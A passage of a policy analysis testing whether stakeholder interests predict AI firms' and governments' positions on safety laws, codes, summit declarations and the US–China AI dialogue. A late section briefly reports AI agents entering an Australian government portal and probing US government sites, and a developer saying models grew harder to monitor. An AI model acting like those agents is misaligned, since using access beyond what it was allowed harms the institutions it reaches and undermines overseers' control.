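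A year after SB 1047, SB 53 required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. Predicting that each company would take the same position on SB 53 as on SB 1047 would have been wrong for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which were all more favorable to the newer bill.

The EU's code of practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most capable ones. Meta said in February 2025 that it would not sign the draft, and it didn't sign the final code. The other six companies had signed in Seoul, so the obvious prediction was that they would sign the code too, and only xAI departed from it. Google and Mistral both signed, although Google had publicly criticised the draft and Mistral's chief executive,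 shortly before the final code appeared, had signed a letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Treating those complaints as refusals would have led to the wrong prediction for both companies.

The rule correctly predicts Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal and Google's opposition to it. Anthropic had just backed the Illinois audits, while Google had asked in 2025 for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The rule gives no clear prediction for OpenAI, which had also backed the Illinois audits but had asked for uniform state rules, which suggests it would oppose a state that went further.

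The White House accord promised controls and audits but left the companies to regulate themselves, so the rule predicts that all seven would sign. Five did, and the entries for the other two are blank.

The tally below scores the method twice, once with the three ambiguous predictions (Google and Mistral on the EU code, OpenAI in Massachusetts) counted as correct and once with them counted as wrong. The last column scores a much simpler rule, that developers sign every voluntary commitment and oppose every law, which requires no knowledge of the companies.

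| Measure | Positions recorded | Hits, read in the method's favour | Hits, read against it | Hits, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SB 1047 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SB 53 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EU Code | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Massachusetts proposal | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| White House accord | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 24 | 21 | 22 |

At best the method gets 80 per cent of positions right, compared with 73 per cent for the simple rule. Excluding the two pledges that produced only signatures leaves 18 positions. The method gets between 9 and 12 of these right, and the simple rule gets 10. This is at best a small gain in accuracy for the work of mapping seven companies.

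Even these scores probably overstate the method's accuracy. Anyone who writes predictions in December 2026 already knows the answers and can unintentionally choose the rule and the earlier statements that fit them. The three ambiguous cases changed the total by three hits, more than the method's largest lead over the simple rule. The blanks may also raise the scores, because companies tend to speak up when their position is clear. The sample is small, and the positions aren't independent, since the companies watch one another. Forecasts written before the companies spoke would be needed to show whether the method has any advantage.

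### Meta, xAI and the European code

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. Cost and business model seem to explain the refusal easily. The code's safety chapter expects developers to track a model's risks after release and act on them. This is hard to do once a model's weights are public, and Meta was the largest American company releasing the weights of its leading models.

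Mistral is a difficult case because it also publishes weights but signed all three chapters. It is based in Paris, sells to European governments and companies, and needs goodwill in Brussels more than Meta does, which may explain the difference. But that explanation is easy to produce afterwards, and the same facts would have explained a refusal just as well, since a small European company with open models had good reason to complain about the cost.

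Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is optional, and a company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does. Meta gave up a simpler way to show compliance but kept its freedom to dispute what the law requires.

xAI's choice is harder to explain by cost. For a frontier developer the safety chapter is the longest and most demanding of the three, so a company that wanted to save effort would have dropped that one first. xAI signed only that one. It said that it supported AI safety, that other parts of the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached. The copyright chapter affects what data a company may train on, which could matter more to xAI than the price of risk assessments. The safety chapter may also have added little, because xAI had already promised a risk framework in Seoul.

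Under either explanation, the analyst has to treat the code as three measures. A company can want one chapter and reject another, and a single row for "the EU Code" can't show that, however carefully the analyst studies xAI's interests.

### Did the firms change, or the bill?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills to address the same dangers, but their requirements were very different.

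| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers publish and follow one |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | For a first violation that caused serious harm, 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million per violation |

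Under SB 1047, the first penalty for a model trained with $100 million of computing power could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53. The newer bill, SB 53, also became milder as it was amended. A California Assembly analysis lists late amendments that cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Another amendment let developers send summaries of risk assessments for internally used models to the state in confidence instead of publishing them.

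The bill's remaining requirements were close to what the leading companies were already doing, which suggests that the bill had changed far more than the companies had. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the requirements would formalise practices it already followed, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches.

Anthropic's conduct in 2024 supports that reading, since its position on SB 1047 changed after the bill's text did. In July it asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

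Trade groups softened their positions less than the developers did. According to the Assembly analysis, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless it was amended. An analyst who inferred members' positions from those of their associations would have missed most of the softening.

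Milder drafting doesn't fully explain OpenAI's support for the Illinois law. The law is much lighter than SB 1047, but it brought back outside audits, and OpenAI had also changed its view of who should regulate. In 2024 it argued that rules on frontier safety belonged to the federal government, but by May 2026 it was asking a state to pass some.

These laws are also difficult to use as tests because legislators had learned what companies would accept and wrote the laws to match. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies support these laws partly because legislators tailored them, so their support is weak evidence of how they would treat a bill that had not been tailored to them.

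Analysts can also reason in a circle if they infer a company's costs from its position on a bill. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of the Illinois bill as a sign that the companies did not expect compliance to be onerous. The inference is sensible, but an analyst who makes it cannot then say that the low cost made their support predictable. The cost estimate has to come from separate evidence, such as auditors' fees or the number of staff assigned to the work.

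### The split in Massachusetts

Amendment 471 to the state's economic development bill, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a large frontier developer to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed the law's transparency rules. The developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator at least every 120 days to judge how dangerous its models are. Together, these requirements would mean about four outside examinations a year, compared with one in Illinois.

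The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents. It would have to consider whether the models could automate AI research, and say whether it disagreed with the developer's own risk report. It would publish a version of its findings within 30 days of delivering them. The developer could choose and pay the evaluator but could not make payment depend on the result. The evaluator would certify its independence to the attorney general. Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

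Business model and relative cost barely help predict the reaction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to closed models, and all could afford the evaluations. They differ in how they want state law to develop. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, describes Anthropic as backing a stronger bill in each successive state. OpenAI wants states to copy one another until their laws amount to a national standard, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI had already pressed New York's governor to match California's law instead of exceeding it.

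With that information, an analyst could have forecast the split between Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-July, before the Senate vote. But it describes what each company was trying to do in 2026. In the terms of the earlier sections, that is an objective, not one of the lasting interests the method is supposed to work from. In September 2025 Anthropic praised a law built on transparency, but ten months later Cesar Fernandez told Politico that the company no longer thought transparency and self-reporting were enough.

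Google objected for a different reason than OpenAI. It said that no testing standards exist yet, which would leave results and compliance uncertain (Drecksler 2026, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*). Two trade groups, CCIA and the Software and Information Industry Association (CCIA and SIIA 2026), had made a similar case on 1 July, when they opposed an earlier draft that contained only the annual audit. They said no credible system existed for carrying out such an audit, and wanted Massachusetts to study the question first, as Virginia had. Their letter would have been a good guide to Google's position, although they also raised concerns about start-ups, even though the audit duty fell only on large frontier developers.

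The text partly supports the objection. The attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to set standards for who may act as an evaluator, but evaluations could start on 1 January 2027, and the amendment does not specify a test method. This may or may not be Google's real reason for objecting. If it is, Google should be willing to accept the same duty with a later start and published standards.

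OpenAI gave several reasons, and they point to different compromises. It told Ryan that frequent reviews would slow the release of models useful for cybersecurity. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, it told lawmakers in August to consider a requirement like Illinois's annual audit and warned against "fragmented oversight". Drecksler reports that it later said it wanted independent assessments handled federally. One evaluation a year might satisfy OpenAI if its main objection is to the frequency of reviews, but if it objects to any state requirement, the negotiators can't satisfy it by changing the bill's terms.

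Anthropic's explanation also has a gap. At an event Anthropic sponsored, Brian Peters, who runs its North American government affairs, said that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework" and that the government needed the power to step in (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). The Massachusetts evaluations meet the first demand but don't give the government that power. The draft federal bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Congress passed it, the state rules that Anthropic praised might not survive. That fits Anthropic's stated condition for preemption, a federal law at least as strong as its own proposals, but recording its position as "supports the Massachusetts bill" would misrepresent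 what it wants in the long run.

The bill's outcome is still undecided. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported on 16 November that the economic development bill remained with a committee of six House and Senate negotiators, who have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a text and bring it to a vote. A State House reporter told the station that nobody outside the talks had a good sense of them and that there was no real urgency. Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) reported that neither chamber held a roll call that week. If the negotiators reach a deal at the deadline, it will come four days after the earliest date the evaluations could start, so they may have to move that date anyway. Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the AI rules, which she left out of her original proposal.

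### Why the White House accord reveals so little

Meta and Anthropic both signed the accord without having to change their policies, even though Meta rejects review before release and Anthropic wants a court to be able to suspend a dangerous model.

A signature is informative to the extent that companies with different aims would act differently when offered the pen. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a company would or would not accept binding outside control. If a willing company would sign the accord 95 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 90 per cent, a signature raises the probability of willingness from 50 to only 51 per cent:

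0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

If a willing company would endorse something like the Massachusetts evaluations half the time and an unwilling one 10 per cent of the time, an endorsement raises the probability that a company is willing from 50 per cent to 83 per cent (0.5 / 0.6). The numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones give the same ranking.

A company might also have signed just to stay on good terms with the administration, which controls large contracts and export licences. Export restrictions had already affected Anthropic in June. Microsoft's absence is also hard to interpret, since it may have declined or the White House may never have asked it to sign.

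Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* discusses the accord alongside several bipartisan bills that would require audits or let the government suspend dangerous systems. None of the bills has become law, and the accord's signatories disagree about them. If analysts learn anything from the accord, it will probably be from what companies do under it, such as whom they hire as auditors and how much the auditors see.

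### Who kept the Seoul commitments

Signatories of the Seoul pledge were to publish their safety frameworks by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Five of the seven developers did so (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft). xAI published a draft, promised to revise it within three months, missed that date, and released a finished version in August. Mistral published nothing by the deadline. The prediction that all seven would sign was correct, but a prediction that all seven would deliver on time would have been wrong about xAI and Mistral.

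Four more companies joined after the summit, which brought the total to twenty. By late 2025 twelve had published frameworks, or 60 per cent.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Few companies had said in measurable terms how much risk they would tolerate or at what point they would pause development, although the Seoul text asks for thresholds. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent.

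The criteria behind those scores are stricter than the pledge, so a company could keep the commitments it made in Seoul and still score badly. The scores do show how much discretion the pledge left companies. When signatories write their own thresholds, a vague framework may count as compliance, and outsiders have trouble identifying which commitment a company broke.

The study also graded documents, and a company can write a good framework and ignore it. Evidence about conduct is thinner and mostly concerns individual releases. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaching the Seoul commitments, under which companies agreed to be open about their testing and the role of governments and other outsiders in it. Google said it was meeting its commitments, whose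 wording is loose enough for both sides to cite.

Even a company that complied on time may not have been influenced by the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google released its first one days before the Seoul summit. Meta and Microsoft are better evidence of an effect, because they published theirs in the final days before the Paris deadline.

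## Testing the method on governments

Governments change leaders on known dates, which allows a test that is rarely possible with companies. If lasting interests decide which safety measures a government accepts, a new president or prime minister should make little difference. The entries below are simplified, and a real forecast would need to divide most of these governments into their component parts.

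| Government | Perceptions | Values | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | It leads the AI race and must stay ahead | Technological lead, growth, security | Most frontier developers; export controls on chips; federal testing |
| China | US controls aim to hold it back | Growth, political control, equal standing with the US | A huge market; strong open-weight developers; influence at the UN |
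| European Union | It is falling behind, and AI can harm people's rights | Rights, competitiveness, a single market | Access to about 450 million consumers; the AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Advanced AI may threaten national security | Growth, security, close ties with Washington | The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models |
| Governments without frontier developers | They may end up dependent on foreign AI | Investment, access, independence | Sites and power for data centres; parts of the chip supply chain; UN votes |

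The American beliefs are easy to document. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We must stay ahead" and President Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

American and Chinese leaders have also each seen calls for restraint as attempts to help the other country. In September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's leadership and state-backed media called Dario Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. A slowdown cannot mainly benefit both countries, so at least one government is wrong, but neither is likely to accept a slowdown while it believes the other would benefit more.

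### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Signing a summit declaration places almost no burden on a government, so the table predicts that all governments will sign. All of them did at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but some did not in Paris in February 2025.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Severe risks from the most capable models | Access, jobs, sustainability and market concentration | Spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary projects |
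| United States | Signed (Biden) | Declined (Trump) | Signed (Trump) |
| United Kingdom | Signed (Sunak) | Declined (Starmer) | Signed (Starmer) |
| China | Signed | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but accepted no specific duties. About sixty signatories endorsed the Paris statement, which focused much less on catastrophe.

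The US refusal in Paris looks like the result of a new president. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. Vice President Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. America's interests in growth and security were much the same as in 2023. But the declaration's subject had also changed, so these two summits alone cannot show how much the change of president mattered.

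The New Delhi declaration helps separate the two explanations because the same administration signed it. More than 80 governments endorsed the declaration. In the same week, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was compatible with that view because it promoted wider use of AI and was not binding. The US government also had reason to please its host, since India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and mineral supply chains, during the summit.

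Britain had a new government too, but it gave a different reason for refusing to sign in Paris. It said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Washington wanted less regulation, so a tougher text might have won over Britain but not the United States. A table of positions would list both as refusing without showing this difference. Critics suspected that Britain was staying close to Trump. If so, its interest in good relations with Washington predicted the refusal better than its stated views on AI.

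### The US–China dialogue

The US and China reached a more concrete agreement in September 2026, just after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com quotes both governments' accounts of the result.

| | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
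| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Other measure | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference probably matters little in practice, because Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with his preferred term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so for Washington both names seem to cover the same technology. But the White House claimed more agreement than Beijing would confirm, which is a reason to check any single government's account of a joint decision.

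The US-China AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports China's commerce ministry as saying that the leaders of the trade talks, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, would run the dialogue and had already held a first session. In May, by contrast, the two countries set up a Board of Trade that appeared to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room", as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* put it. Trade officials therefore belong on the list of actors, and a tariff dispute could interrupt talks about AI incidents. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

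Bessent described his plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also wanted each government to have a direct way to alert the other to serious incidents. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

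China's public summary listed neither testing nor human command as a work area, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

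Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Given the confusion over names in September, the analyst should look for a Chinese text before coding Beijing's position from Bessent's interview.

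The military agreement was also less new than it sounded. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and their governments had held talks on AI risks in Geneva earlier that year. Interests were a good predictor here, because two American presidents with very different views on regulation accepted similar limits with the same rival.

### Why rivals may accept alerts and refuse a slowdown

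A government can expect to gain from either measure if its rival cooperates, but the two measures differ greatly in what it stands to lose if the rival does not. Let *g* be its gain when the rival keeps the agreement, *l* its loss when the rival breaks it, and *p* the probability that the rival will keep it. Taking part is worthwhile if:

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, so *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

Suppose, using invented values, that an alert channel brings a gain of 2 if both governments use it and a loss of 0.1 to a government that uses it alone. A government should join if it thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that its rival will cooperate. Now suppose a slowdown brings a gain of 10, but a loss of 40 if the rival secretly carries on. The government then needs to be more than 80 per cent sure. If inspections caught cheating early enough to cut the loss to 5, the threshold would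 fall to 33 per cent, although the inspectors might learn valuable secrets.

As in the game between two developers, a slowdown would also need penalties if a government did better by cheating while its rival complied.

The two governments also share some dangers that come from neither of them. Bessent's suggested topics for the talks included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Either government would give up little of its lead by warning the other about such a group.

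In practice, Washington has kept cooperation separate from competition. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a rule took effect that makes it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced American chips in other countries, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead and Xi spoke of managing differences that the two sides could not yet resolve.

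America's willingness to talk may depend on its belief that it leads the AI race. *China Economy* (2026), a CNBC page, quotes Bessent as saying in May that the discussions were possible "because we are in the lead". He doubted that they would be happening if China had the same lead. By that reasoning, a Chinese breakthrough could end the talks just when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

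Agreeing to a channel is also easier than using it. In February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and Beijing declined. Reporting an AI incident would mean admitting a failure to a rival, possibly before the government had told its own public. The two governments are therefore much more likely to open the channel than to use it promptly in a crisis.

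### What the EU postponed and what it kept

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models. The main high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law.

It did not change the other timetable. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines.

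Official statements were a poor guide to the delay. In July 2025, when companies were asking for a pause, a Commission spokesman explicitly ruled one out, but the Commission proposed one in November. Ursula von der Leyen was its president on both dates, and the EU's interests in rights and growth had not changed.

Practical evidence was more useful. The technical standards companies needed to show compliance were behind schedule, and the Commission had made competitiveness a priority after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's economic weakness. Someone following the standards committees could have predicted the delay while the Commission was still denying it.

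Relative cost helps explain which duties were not delayed. High-risk rules affect many European manufacturers, banks and public bodies. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply to only a few developers, most of them American, and most of those had signed the code of practice. But interests could also have explained the opposite choice. Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, which gave Brussels a reason to delay the duties on American developers first.

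National interests predicted positions better during the negotiation of the act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral is French, and Aleph Alpha was then Germany's best-known developer of language models. All three governments still accepted binding rules within three months, because they had obtained concessions and blocking the whole act would have been worse for them than accepting the clause they disliked.

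### Washington against the states

The dispute over preemption shows why "the United States" is too broad an actor even for a forecast about American law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Party was a poor predictor of this outcome, since Republicans controlled both chambers and Trump's administration wanted light regulation. The office a person held was a better predictor. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the ban, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had opposed it. State officials of both parties have an interest in keeping their authority.

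Local industry mattered too. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter ban with Senator Ted Cruz and then abandoned it. Tennessee has a large music industry and had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate performers' voices without permission. An analyst who knew of her interest in protecting musicians could have predicted her objection, but not the 99 votes against the ban, which became possible only after the compromise collapsed and the ban's sponsors gave it up.

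In December 2025 Trump tried another route, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 proposed three years of preemption instead of ten. The Senate vote had led supporters of preemption to expect less, though it did not change what Washington wanted.

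The executive branch is divided as well. Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, was slow to restrict sales of certain chips to China. The November chip rule then appeared under Commerce's name, but Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Coding the rule as Commerce's own position would therefore credit the wrong department with the initiative. Asked about the disagreement, Bessent said that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions. His answer doesn't show whether the dispute was over, because an official would say this either way.

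### Governments without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but some control resources that developers or the larger powers need. The Dutch government can refuse export licences for the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. In the Delft table of dependence, these resources are important and hard to replace, so an agreement to limit computing power would depend heavily on both governments.

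Governments that host data centres have a weaker version of the same power. Head Topics reports that the November rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. These governments control permits and electricity, and could help inspectors identify who rents the machines. But they compete for investment, and a developer can often build elsewhere. The rule also exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, so the host governments have little to gain from bargaining over those companies' access to chips.

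A government can also block a product from its market. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later after adding privacy information and age checks. Italy got these changes by acting alone, but they were fairly cheap to make. Delaying a frontier model would cost its developer more than losing one national market for a month, so a demand for a delay would probably need the whole EU behind it.

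Technical skill is another resource. Britain, Japan and Singapore have public institutes that study the safety of advanced models, and their findings can make an agreement more credible to rivals who distrust each other's tests. The institutes usually need developers' consent to get access to the models. A developer that refused would lose little in a small country unless testing was a condition of selling there.

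Smaller governments also bring numbers and legitimacy. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. China has an interest in this majority. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Even if the vote gives the panel authority, American developers can still refuse to cooperate with it.

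### Public preferences, new leaders and incidents

UN votes are one of the few records that cover nearly every government on the same question, but they show little when almost all governments vote the same way. The 117 votes in favour do not distinguish governments that want binding limits on AI from those that want a seat on a panel. Another 74 members abstained or did not vote, and their entries should mostly stay blank. A better study would code governments' written submissions on a scale like the one for control over model releases, then test whether having a frontier developer, relying on the United States for security or changing leaders best predicts a government's score.

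Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is systematic, but it measured the preferences of citizens, not governments. They used its results to predict support for different combinations of rules in China, Europe and the United States. Respondents in all three agreed to a fairly high degree on rules that put safety first and combined government authority with international collaboration. Lundgren and Tallberg consider the EU's AI Act close to this model.

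These preferences would have poorly predicted the two largest powers' diplomacy. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, but their government promotes the UN. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the US opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, but American respondents had shown no comparable hostility to international rules. Both governments may be responding more to each other than to their citizens. China can gain influence from a process in which most members are developing countries, while the United States has more to lose from rules that other countries help write.

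The change of president also had a large effect at the UN. In March 2024 the Biden administration led a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which passed without a vote. Less than two years later, the US was voting almost alone against the scientific panel. Its companies still led the field and it still saw China as its main rival, but the new president had a different belief about whether international institutions protect or threaten an American lead. The method covers that belief under perceptions, but an analyst could not have inferred it from the country's interests.

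The effect of incidents is harder to assess. OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government portal and American government sites, and the talks' agenda came to include agents that nobody can control, which suggests that incidents affected what the governments discussed. The incidents probably did not start the talks, because Bessent was already describing talks with China in May, before the June break-in at the Australian portal. Anthropic's Mythos model had by then alarmed officials with its capacity for cyberattacks, so a new capability may have mattered more than any accident.

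Trump's statements shifted during the autumn. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports, though not at the price of "trillions of dollars of value". Between the two statements, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed government sites, and Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. Either event could explain the softer tone, and so could a wish to sound agreeable after meeting Xi. His response to a federal bill with a power to block releases would show whether his position had moved, because signing it would lose him some support among the companies and donors who oppose it.

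## Why AI firms often lack stable, identifiable interests

A change of president explains part of the shift in the US government's positions. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same chief executives in 2026 as in 2023, but both companies changed their views on who should be able to stop a dangerous model, and Anthropic's view varied within six months. Stakeholder analysis can account for these changes if the companies' underlying interests stayed the same, but it is harder to apply if they had no settled interests to identify.

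### Learning what to want

The political scientist Cornelia Woll argued in *Firm Interests* (2008) that large companies often discover what they want from a policy while governments are making it. She studied telecommunications companies and airlines during negotiations over opening their markets to foreign competition. Some came to support liberalisation as they worked with trade officials and began to see themselves as global competitors. An outsider would have expected them to resist, because many had grown as national monopolies or behind protective rules. The companies wanted profit throughout, but that goal was too general to determine their position on a complicated agreement.

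Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson doubted business support for a different reason. In *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), they argued that the Depression had made some such law hard to avoid, and that employers who backed the Social Security Act of 1935 were adjusting to this rather than expressing a real preference. David Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, used the history of Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, to argue that business support for a social programme can be genuine.

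The two kinds of support can look identical. Suppose two companies value three outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | No law | Mild law | Strict law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that is adjusting | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Company that wants the mild law | 4 | 6 | 0 |

If the mild law fails, a strict one passes with probability *q*. Blocking the mild law is then worth 10(1 − *q*) to the adjusting company, which supports the mild law only if *q* is above 0.4. The other company supports it at any *q*. Support is therefore better evidence of a real preference when a strict law looks unlikely. By this test, Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53 in 2025, when Washington was hostile to regulation, is stronger evidence of a real preference than its calls for regulation after the November 2026 elections.

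Woll's argument goes further, because a company that does not yet know how a law would affect it could not fill in either row.

### Where the instability comes from

An AI company often cannot calculate how a rule would affect it because the effect depends on what future models will do. Suppose a waiting period would cost a company $2 billion a year and a serious accident would cost it $100 billion. The rule would save the company money if it lowered the yearly chance of an accident by more than 2 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough, so two of the company's executives could disagree in good faith about whether the rule is in its interest.

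OpenAI's public statements show how much a firm's beliefs about controlling AI can change. Bernama (2024) quotes Jason Kwon, a senior executive, telling a forum in Seoul that more capable AI systems are also "in a lot of ways more controllable". In November 2026 the company wrote that models had become harder to monitor as their capability grew, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A delay mostly postpones systems that would be easier to control if Kwon was right, but gives researchers time they need if the later statement is right.

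Some companies also have several roles, and a rule can help a company in one role and hurt it in another. Google develops its own models, sells computing power to Anthropic and owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025. Suppose a rule cost Anthropic $1 billion in profit and led it to buy $500 million less computing power from Google, on which Google would have made a 30 per cent profit. Google would lose $140 million as a shareholder and $150 million as a supplier. It would gain overall only if customers who switched to its own models brought in more than $290 million in profit. Outsiders do not know what the real amounts would be, and the staff who write Google's policy papers may not either.

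When groups inside a company disagree, the company may lack a consistent ranking of options even if each group has one. This can happen, for example, when executives need the backing of two out of three groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | No rule | Audits | Agency veto |
| Staff | Audits | Agency veto | No rule |
| Founders | Agency veto | No rule | Audits |

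The founders rank audits last because they think audits cost money without stopping a dangerous model. Investors and founders prefer no rule to audits, investors and staff prefer audits to a veto, and staff and founders prefer a veto to no rule. These preferences form what social-choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle, so the company's position depends on which two options a legislature is comparing. Companies seldom decide by majority vote, but their executives need support from groups that want different things.

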